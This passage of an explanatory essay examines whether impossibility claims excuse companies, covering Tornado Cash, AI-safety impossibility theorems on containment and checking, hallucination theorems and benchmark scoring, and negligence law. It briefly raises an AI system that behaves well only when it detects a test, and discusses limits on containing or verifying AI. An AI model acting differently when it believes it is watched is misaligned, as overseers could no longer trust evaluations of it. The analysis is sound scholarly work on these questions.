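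Instagram retreated from encryption during the New Mexico trial, which suggests that the worry is reasonable, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the change. The essay that Schneier quoted describes another bad incentive: for companies, "ignorance is safer than inquiry." Meta's internal research on groomers became evidence against it. Similarly, by building NeuralHash, Apple helped its opponents argue that detection was feasible.

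But liability always discourages something, and protecting a company from it leaves victims to bear the harm. The worry about a hidden ban is strongest when a company could have avoided liability only by reading or scanning private messages, and much weaker when it could have stopped introducing children to strangers without changing its encryption. Judge Biedscheid's order mostly falls into the second group. The jury's verdict is harder to place because jurors do not give reasons. A cautious company may drop encryption simply because it cannot tell whether encryption counted against Meta.

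### Tornado Cash

The developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the path of cryptocurrency payments, gave up more control than Apple or Meta did. A user pays a fixed sum into a shared pool, along with a code derived from a secret number. The user can then withdraw the same sum to a new account by proving mathematically that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Programs on the Ethereum network run the pools automatically, and in 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change the programs that run the main pools.

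The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law covers property, and the judges decided that software no one can alter does not qualify. The government lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

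Roman Storm, one of the founders, still went on trial that summer. Prosecutors argued that he and his partners had kept running a business around the pools, including the website most customers used to reach them, and could have added checks there. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges, which concerned money laundering and sanctions evasion.

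These two outcomes are compatible because the Fifth Circuit decided whether a program was property, while the jury decided whether Storm had joined a conspiracy to run an unlicensed business. Storm could not change the pools, but he might still be responsible for what he could change and for his earlier decision to release software he would be unable to control.

The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralized finance, told the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer whose code is later misused". That is an overstatement, because the prosecution also relied on what Storm did after publishing the code, but a developer cannot tell from a one-line verdict how much of that conduct was necessary for a conviction. Judge Katherine Polk Failla could explain this when she rules on Storm's request for an acquittal.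 She had not done so by late August 2026, when she moved his retrial on the other charges to 26 April 2027, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported. His existing conviction carries a sentence of up to five years in prison.

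## What do impossibility theorems about AI safety prove?

Companies in the encryption disputes mostly argued that they could not read what their users sent. In disputes over AI, the usual claim is that nobody can give a safety guarantee, an assurance that a system will never behave in a specified harmful way. The best-known theorem behind this claim shows that no single procedure can judge every possible program, but it does not rule out judging a particular one.

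### A checker for every program

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to build another program, D, which takes the code of any program and runs H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. D then loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and cannot be correct in every case.

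*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. A book's author can always look up its entry and do the opposite.

Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the same limit applies to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for every program. One such question is whether a program ever outputs the letter X. Suppose a program Q does. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, you could write a new program that runs T on I with its output hidden, then runs Q. The new program outputs an X if T stops and nothing if T runs forever. Anyone who could always detect the X could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

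Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, replace the letter X with harm. Their program HaltHarm runs program T on input I, then runs a routine called HarmHumans. They assume that T cannot hurt anyone while it runs, because it has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore causes harm exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm checker would again solve the halting problem.

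The proof is correct. To apply it to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain every such machine. They concede that a checker might work with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

Some of the publicity left out this concession. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, said in its announcement, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, that they had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI "would not be possible". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly concludes from Turing's work that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

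The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected to such readings in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers work on particular ones. CSER also suggests that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. This has become harder since 2021 because AI agents now routinely write and run their own code, although their operators can still limit how long the code runs and what it can access.

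Fox (2024) raises a different objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, which is that Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes and cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. Harm, for instance, depends on what the machine is connected to, since a command that opens a valve in a factory does nothing in a simulator. The HaltHarm proof avoids this problem only by giving every program access to a harmful action.

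### What the theorem leaves open

A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate undecidability with "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No procedure can identify them for every size of machine. In 2021 there were still about 40 machines with five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the last of these cases with a computer-checked proof, and confirmed that the longest-running five-state machine that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using 29,511 smaller theorems.

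Ordinary neural networks belong to a restricted class of programs that always stop, because they do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. Melo and colleagues point out that if a network's input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs and test each output against a rule for what is acceptable. Whether the network is safe by that rule is therefore decidable. But a prompt of only 125 characters can take 1,000 bits, which allows about 10^301 inputs. The obstacle is then the amount of computation required, which better methods might reduce.

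**A bounded running time** can make a program's behavior checkable. A checker can find out whether a program will do something forbidden in its first million steps by simulating those steps. This matters for AI agents, which call a model repeatedly and may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose a counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent into a final state. They suggest allowing about 2^5 final states, few enough for human experts to examine one by one. In the earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they concede that a guarantee of stopping makes alignment checkable but does not guarantee it. An agent can still do a great deal of damage before it stops. Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one, but admit that the main difficulty is writing the rule for what is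 unacceptable.

A checker that may answer "not proved safe" can always finish and never approve a harmful program, as long as it may reject some safe ones. Many programming languages already work this way, rejecting any program whose data types the compiler cannot show to be consistent. A law could likewise require developers to supply a proof of safety before release, and nobody would need to decide whether a rejected system was in fact safe. The theorem does not limit how well such a checker could do on the programs people actually write. However, a checker that rejects everything also never approves a harmful program, and a strict rule might reject nearly all of today's large language models.

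### Forty more theorems

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty results and sorts them by mechanism. Some, such as Rice's theorem, limit deduction. Others limit induction, or learning from finite experience. These include the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Other results concern systems that work differently inside but look identical from outside, so observation cannot tell them apart. Others establish trade-offs. Kenneth Arrow, for example, proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Finally, some concern problems whose solutions would take too long to compute.

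Not all of these theorems apply to real systems. The no-free-lunch average gives worlds of pure noise the same weight as worlds with regular patterns, so it is no reason to expect learning to fail in ours. Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some theorems have "implicit assumptions that limit application", and their table identifies them. They mark the claim that nobody can explain an advanced AI's decisions as unproved, and note that the claim treats an explanation as a kind of proof. They rate Yampolskiy's own thesis, that AI is uncontrollable, as proved only loosely and "under degenerate conditions". Overall, they conclude that the limits on deduction rule out "100%-guarantees for security". This is too strong if it refers to every individual system, because Rice's theorem rules out only a general method.

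*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some language models cannot be made safe by adding weaker external filters.

### *The Alignment Trap*

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims far more than Alfonseca and colleagues did. Yao argues that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, rests on a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule for good behaviour. But to teach a system a rule, they would need examples that cover it completely, and for that they would have to know the whole rule already. This argument gives good reason to doubt that training will ever produce perfect behaviour, but little reason to doubt that it can produce good behaviour, because machine learning is useful precisely when the examples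 are incomplete.

The paper makes four assumptions:

- The system is flexible enough to learn any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a given set of inputs.
- A system counts as safe only if no possible input leads to catastrophe.
- More error never means less risk.
- As systems become more powerful, the error that society will accept shrinks towards zero.

The second and fourth assumptions come close to requiring perfection, so the conclusion that nobody can meet the requirement is not surprising. Yao then offers five "pillars of impossibility", arguing that safe systems are too rare to find, too hard to check, too hard to learn from data and too complicated to store, and that training for ability makes systems less safe.

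The pillar about checking has the best proof. It turns a logical formula with m variables, each true or false, into a system that behaves safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true in all 2^m cases. Deciding whether it is true in all of them is coNP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for coNP-complete problems. The result therefore depends on that assumption, and like Rice's theorem, it concerns a method that must work for every system.

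The proof also covers only error rates below 2^-m for inputs of m bits. If inputs are 30 bits or longer, 2^-m is smaller than one in a billion, so the proof does not apply to an error rate of one in a billion. Yao thinks that high-stakes uses require an error rate no higher than that, and is mistaken that the proof covers this requirement for any sufficiently complex system. The proof does apply to shorter inputs, but there are at most about 540 million of them, and a computer can try them all. For long inputs, about three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Yao replies to this kind of argument that a capable system may seek out its own rare failures, which is a fair objection when the inputs in use differ from the random test inputs.

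Yao's proof that safe systems are too rare to find does not work. Yao tries to show that they take up zero volume in the space of all possible parameter settings, but the proof gives each network a safety margin that changes smoothly with its parameters. If a network's margin is above the required level, sufficiently small parameter changes will keep it there, so the safe networks around it fill a small ball with a volume greater than zero. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. Even zero volume wouldn't prove that safe systems can't be found, because engineers don't choose parameters at random. They can set a parameter to exactly zero, for example, although a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of producing that value.

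The other pillars are closer to informal arguments. For example, Yao asserts that real-world safety rules contain more information than any feasible network could store, but does not measure either quantity.

The paper is inconsistent about what its arguments prove. Near the beginning, Yao calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible", but later writes, "This is not a declaration of impossibility", and recommends research into systems that are safe by construction. Yao thinks that building machine-learning systems without safety guarantees would count as "criminally negligent" in any other field, though a defendant might cite the lack of guarantees as an excuse.

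### *The Accountability Horizon*

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove something about responsibility itself. They consider groups of people and AI agents who influence one another in a loop. In one of their examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose decisions go back to the diagnostic model. They propose four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the members of such a group:

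- **Attributability:** only those who had a causal effect on the outcome bear any responsibility.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then score each AI agent's autonomy from 0 to 1, based on how often it acts without human approval and how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. They argue that if the lowest score in the loop is Λ, nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. A loop of n members can therefore carry at most n(1 − Λ) of the responsibility. With three members and Λ = 0.7, the maximum is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The axioms conflict whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, a threshold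 they call the accountability horizon.

The addition is right, but courts do not follow the foreseeability axiom. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing there is a 1% chance of hitting someone, and hits someone. The axiom limits the driver's share to 1%. The other 99% is assigned to nobody, even though the example involves no AI. In a negligence case, a court may ask whether the harm was foreseeable, but if it was, the driver can owe the full amount. Strict liability need not depend on foresight.

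The model also leaves out the company that built the agents. It concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, and it treats how each agent responds as fixed. But the company chose how the agents respond, and a different choice could have led to a different outcome, so most people would look to the company first when assigning responsibility.

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that every system of accountability "from Roman tort law to the EU AI Act" assumes that some identifiable agent was sufficiently involved in the outcome and able to foresee it. Roman law is a poor example, because it made the occupier of a building pay for damage from things thrown out of the windows, no matter who threw them.

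The paper is more careful elsewhere. Its hospital example scores 0.175 and a trading system scores 0.621, both below the threshold of about 0.667 for a loop of three. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups but acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency. They also say the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if the first axiom requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They mention one existing legal tool for this, joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers.

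### Proving one system safe

Some researchers accept Rice's theorem and try to design systems that come with proofs. In 2024 a group including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark proposed a programme called "Guaranteed Safe AI", which has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI will act in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world. Melo and colleagues support a related proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build AI systems from components with proven properties.

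None of this conflicts with the theorems, because the developer can choose a design that is easy to verify and hold back any system that lacks a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restricted systems could address problems like epidemics and poverty, but that is a judgement about usefulness, not part of their proof.

The difficulty is in the first two parts. For an insulin pump, engineers can model how blood sugar responds to a dose and specify a safe range. For a chatbot, they would need a model of the people who talk to it. Yao is most persuasive when he asks for a complete specification of "don't manipulate humans". Even a flawless proof that the system meets an incomplete specification could fail to rule out the harm that people care about.

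Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. In formal verification, a person or an AI model writes a proof that a program has a certain property, and a separate program checks every step. Nobody has to trust the author, since a faulty proof should fail the check. This work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human labour. The agents also found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

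Suppose someone proves that an image-reading library cannot crash with a memory error on any file of up to a megabyte. That is a safety guarantee in the full sense, and testing alone could provide it only by trying every such file.

It is also narrow, and does not cover larger files or mistakes other than memory errors. A library can be free of memory errors and still calculate the wrong answer. A proof about a program also does not automatically cover the software that the program runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a data-compression program that had been formally verified in Lean, a widely used proof language. Automated testing found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The bug was in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run.

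Proofs about conventional software are not evidence of how a language model will behave, but they are a reason to be cautious about impossibility claims. Rice's theorem has always applied to ordinary software, yet people have verified some of it, and the main obstacle to verifying more has been the cost of labour.

### The comparison with backdoors

The theorem about harm checkers proves that every checker misjudges some program, but that program can differ from one checker to the next. The theorem therefore does not prove that nobody can show a particular AI system to be safe. That conclusion wrongly assumes that there is one program every checker misjudges.

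A related result does concern particular programs. For any fixed, consistent set of mathematical axioms rich enough to describe computation, some programs never stop, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. If one of them replaces T in HaltHarm, the result is a harmless program that nobody can prove harmless from the same axioms. A real AI system could be like this, but nobody has shown that one is, and a developer who needs a proof can choose a different design.

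The case against backdoors depends on the claim that every way of giving the police access would add more risk than society should accept. One good design would refute that claim, and critics of backdoors have only engineering experience to support it. The AI theorems don't help establish a claim of this kind. They prove that there is no universal checker for AI safety, but a developer with one system to verify doesn't need a universal checker, so developers are still free to look for one good system.

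Some of the individual arguments are more alike. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem. Similarly, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer showed that their version of access to old messages would provide extractable witness encryption. But Turing proved the halting problem unsolvable, while extractable witness encryption is only something nobody knows how to build in practice. *The Accountability Horizon* resembles *Keys Under Doormats* on the conflict between forward secrecy and access to old messages. Each shows that certain requirements cannot all hold together and leaves open which one to give up.

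The two debates also differ in whether anyone is trying to make the system fail. In Turing's proof, the program D is built after the checker, solely to make it fail. A developer who wants approval, by contrast, has every reason to write a program that is easy to check. Attackers do study a security system to find the case its designers missed, so the worst case is a more realistic guide to backdoors than to most software verification. An AI system that behaved well only when it detected a test would be an exception, because it would be much closer to D.

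## Must language models make false statements?

A hallucination is a false but plausible statement from a language model. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A company whose chatbot makes false statements can cite two theorems that seem to show the mistakes were unavoidable. Both are correct, but neither shows that a particular product had to make as many false statements as it did.

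### Truths chosen to defeat every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove the broader result. They treat a language model as a program that gives one answer to each question, and assume that each question has exactly one correct answer. Their proof works much like Turing's, in which the program D does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts.

Imagine a table with a row for every model and a column for every question. Here is a version with three of each, where the answers are yes or no:

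| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| "Correct" answer | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal, so Model 1 is wrong about Question 1, Model 2 about Question 2 and Model 3 about Question 3. The same method works for an endless list of models, including every program that runs about as fast as today's language models. If questions can have more than two possible answers, the correct answer to each question can be chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, which makes every model wrong infinitely often.

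Xu and colleagues chose the "correct" answers to make the models fail, without reference to facts about the world. They prove that some imaginable set of truths would make every model on the list fail, but not that the truths about birthdays or drug doses form such a set. They argue that the result carries over because their formal world is "a part of the real world", but this does not follow, since a model only has to match the truths that actually hold.

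They also list real problems that are too hard for current models. One is to write out every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet. At 50 letters, there are more than a million billion strings. But Bowen Xu (*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, 2025) replies that a model can truthfully answer such a request with "I am not able to solve that".

Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers does not hallucinate, and that their theorem about models in general does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database or search engine, as many chatbots now do. Their practical advice would not help a careless company, because they think nobody should let a language model make safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as a knowledge base or human control.

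### Infinitely many failures that hardly ever happen

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model would fail on infinitely many questions if the correct answers were chosen adversarially. But an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. Suppose half of all users ask Question 1, a quarter ask Question 2, an eighth ask Question 3, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly fails on infinitely many questions, yet it gives a wrong answer less than once in a million times.

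Suzuki and colleagues prove that a developer can make a language model's error rate as low as desired, whatever the correct answers are, given enough training data that is all correct and drawn from the same mix of questions that users will ask. Their proof uses a program that memorizes the answers to short questions and leaves all other answers blank, so it can need an enormous amount of data. There are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 letters and spaces, and in the worst case the program would have to see nearly all of them.

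No company could collect that much data, so this theorem does not show that very low error rates are achievable in practice. It does show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors customers encounter. Suzuki and colleagues note that people have cited such arguments to claim that hallucinations "can't be stopped". In their view, if a model errs often enough to matter, its data or algorithm is at fault.

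Bowen Xu objects that users' questions will not always resemble the training data. A turkey that a farmer feeds every day may expect this to continue, until the farmer slaughters it. Any system that generalizes from past experience can make the same kind of mistake, including a second model trained to catch the first one's errors. The objection is correct, but it does not establish how many mistakes to expect. A second model that catches nine errors in ten is still well worth having. People also make mistakes when they generalize, and the law still expects them to take care.

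### Facts that appear only once

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) is more useful because it gives a rate. It depends on calibration, an idea from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the information it generates with a given probability appears about that often in natural text.

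The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. The training data will leave out many of these. To estimate how many, we can remove one statement from the data at random. It will be missing from the remaining data exactly when it appeared only once. The share of statements that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be new. This method goes back to Turing.

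A calibrated model must give new statements roughly the probability they have in natural text. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. As a result, the model generates false statements at about the same rate as the fraction of facts that appear only once in its training data.

Kalai and Vempala proved this for text that a model generates without any question. Kalai and colleagues extended it to answers, including "I don't know". They show that with a probability of at least 99%,

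error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the data. W is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, or the smallest such number if it varies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives answers that it rates above a certain probability and how often real text contains those answers. In a calibrated model, δ is zero.

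Suppose the data contain a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/W is about 0.5%. The term containing N is also about 0.5%. If users ask about people as often as the data mention them, a perfectly calibrated model will therefore be wrong on at least 19% of birthday questions. Kalai and colleagues give the same example but round the minimum to 20%. They also describe a calibrated method that would be wrong on no more than about 20%, so the minimum for calibrated models is almost exact.

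The minimum rate of false statements is much lower for other kinds of facts. Einstein's birthday appears in the data many times, and arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for models to invent the titles of books and articles, which usually appear in several places. They mention lawyers who had to pay $5,000 after submitting court cases that a model had made up. Published judgments probably also appear in several places, so the theorem does little to excuse invented court cases, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

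Some errors come from a weak model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

### Answering "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude from their theorem that hallucination is inevitable. The theorem applies to calibrated models, and a developer can give up calibration.

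Developers build a language model in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text, which tends to make it calibrated, meaning that the statements it rates as likely, taken together, appear in real text about as often as it predicts. If they were rarer or more common, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve the model's predictions, so training tends to remove the mismatch. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the base model to give helpful and accurate answers, and this need not preserve calibration. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions showed good calibration before post-training and worse calibration afterwards.

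The bound in the 2025 theorem applies even to models that can answer "I don't know." A calibrated model gives that answer only about as often as it appears in its training data. To get below the bound, a model has to give it more often.

A model that states a birthday if its training data included it, and otherwise answers "I don't know", makes no errors. It assigns high probability to all of its own answers but to only about 80% of the answers in real text, because the other 20% concern people missing from its data. Its miscalibration, δ, is therefore about 20%, and the floor on its errors falls to zero. Miscalibration here means only that the model doesn't imitate people who state facts missing from its training data.

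Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds to everything else with "I don't know". Such a limited program would have little commercial value.

Their counterexample also shows that a model that abstains can withhold correct answers. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, answering them all gives users about 700 correct answers and 300 false ones, while declining them all gives users no answers. Declining may be better for questions about drug doses and worse for a pub quiz. Bowen Xu adds that a system that repeats only what it has memorized cannot reason. A system that can reason should be able to work out 1 × 2 from the facts that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding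 it to itself.

A partial answer can avoid false statements and still be more useful than a refusal. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) gives the example of a model that has information about trade talks between two countries but not about their outcome. The model could invent a 15% cut in tariffs or refuse to discuss the talks. It could also describe the talks and admit that it does not know how they ended, which is more honest but may annoy the user.

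Karpowicz also proves that under certain conditions, if different parts of a model compete over the same fact, no method of combining their knowledge can be truthful, avoid unearned confidence, use all the relevant knowledge and give the best possible answer all at once. Despite the paper's title, Karpowicz acknowledges that this does not prove that the answer must be false.

### Tests that reward guessing

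Developers can train models to abstain, yet finished products still often guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right scores better on average than abstaining, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train their models to guess.

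"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test instructions include a confidence threshold, t, above which a model should answer. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should say "I don't know." At 95%, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

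On this account, hallucination persists partly because of a convention that people could change. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and under their explanation the whole industry shares the blame. Developers do face pressure from tests, but each company decides what to reward when it trains a product.

### How much models differ

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. This measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false.

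In autumn 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they guessed on questions they could not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of such questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon on 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 55% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at their highest effort setting.

Carbon's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 54. That score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. If it had guessed as readily as Astra and still got 59% right, about 24% of its answers would have been wrong.

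A model with a low hallucination rate can still be a strong one. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon equalled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall index, and that its gains came partly from fewer hallucinations. Carbon took first place a month later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in that index, so at least one overall ranking now penalizes guessing, much as Kalai and colleagues had recommended.

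A low rate does not make a model useful either. On an earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declined or only partly answered nearly every question it did not get right.

A company can also change its rate quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. (The firm changed the questions in October, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones.) The share of facts that appear only once in the world's text cannot have fallen nearly that much between two releases. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI made the new model guess less often.

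A minimum error rate above zero does little to show whether a company took reasonable care unless we also know how far the product exceeded it. If the minimum were one wrong answer in a million and a chatbot was wrong one time in five, the theorem would explain almost none of its mistakes. Even the 19% minimum in the birthday example is for calibrated models, and companies mostly sell post-trained models, which may not be calibrated. A company that relies on the theorem would need to show the minimum error rate for its own product on the questions its customers ask.

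Comparisons with rival products are better evidence of what was achievable, but they also have limits. AA-Omniscience tests recall, so it may be a poor guide to a chatbot that looks up its answers. Both Gemini models were available only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them, so another company might not have been able to build its product on them. If a company could have reduced false answers only by withholding many correct ones, its customers might have been worse off.

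## What do liability rules assume about what can be prevented?

An old maxim, usually traced to the Roman jurist Celsus, holds that nobody is bound to do the impossible. An AI company could cite it to argue that courts should not require developers to eliminate every error if none can. But the maxim does not rule out making the company pay for the harm that false answers cause, because paying for harm does not require the ability to prevent it, as when insurers promise to cover storm damage.

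Negligence law imposes a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Strict liability imposes only a duty to pay for harm. Neither rule assumes that anyone can prevent all harm, but they differ on who bears the cost of harm that occurs despite reasonable care.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create a "responsibility gap". On the traditional view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and have some control over it. The maker of a machine that keeps learning cannot predict what it will do, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible. The machine cannot be held responsible either. Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he considered that unrealistic.

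The maker still controlled whether to release the machine. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry wind cannot predict which house will burn, but knows enough to deserve blame. Likewise, a company that releases a chatbot knowing it invents drug doses deserves blame even if it cannot foresee which patient will take the wrong one.

This reply works when the company could foresee the kind of harm and the risk was too great to take. It is weaker when releasing the system was a reasonable decision. Suppose a diagnostic program saves a hundred patients for every one it harms, and nobody knows how to improve it. It is hard to blame anyone for using it, so Matthias may be right that nobody is at fault for the harm.

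But the injured patient can still receive compensation. A zoo has to pay when its tiger bites a visitor, even if the keepers were careful and could not have predicted the attack. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by European Commission researchers, recounts that experts advising the Commission in 2019 saw no need to make AI systems legal persons, because existing people and organizations could bear liability for the harm. Matthias's gap is therefore mainly a gap in blame, and legislators can decide separately who pays.

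### What negligence requires

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on it. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, times the size of the loss, L. Under this formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

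Suppose a company's chatbot gives a million answers a year, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong answer costs somebody $1,000. The company could pay $2 million for a check that reduces the error rate to 0.4%, and another $5 million for a second check that reduces it to 0.3%.

| Precautions | Cost of checks | Wrong answers | Harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
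| First check | $2 million | 4,000 | $4 million | $6 million |
| Both checks | $7 million | 3,000 | $3 million | $10 million |

The first check costs $2 million and prevents $6 million of harm, so a careful company would use it. The second costs $5 million and prevents only $1 million of harm, so the company can reasonably leave it out. It then owes nothing for the 4,000 wrong answers that remain, and the people who relied on them bear the $4 million loss.

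A theorem showing that the error rate can never reach zero would not change any of this, because the calculation does not depend on reaching zero. Evidence that the first check did not work, or that it cost far more than $2 million, would help the company.

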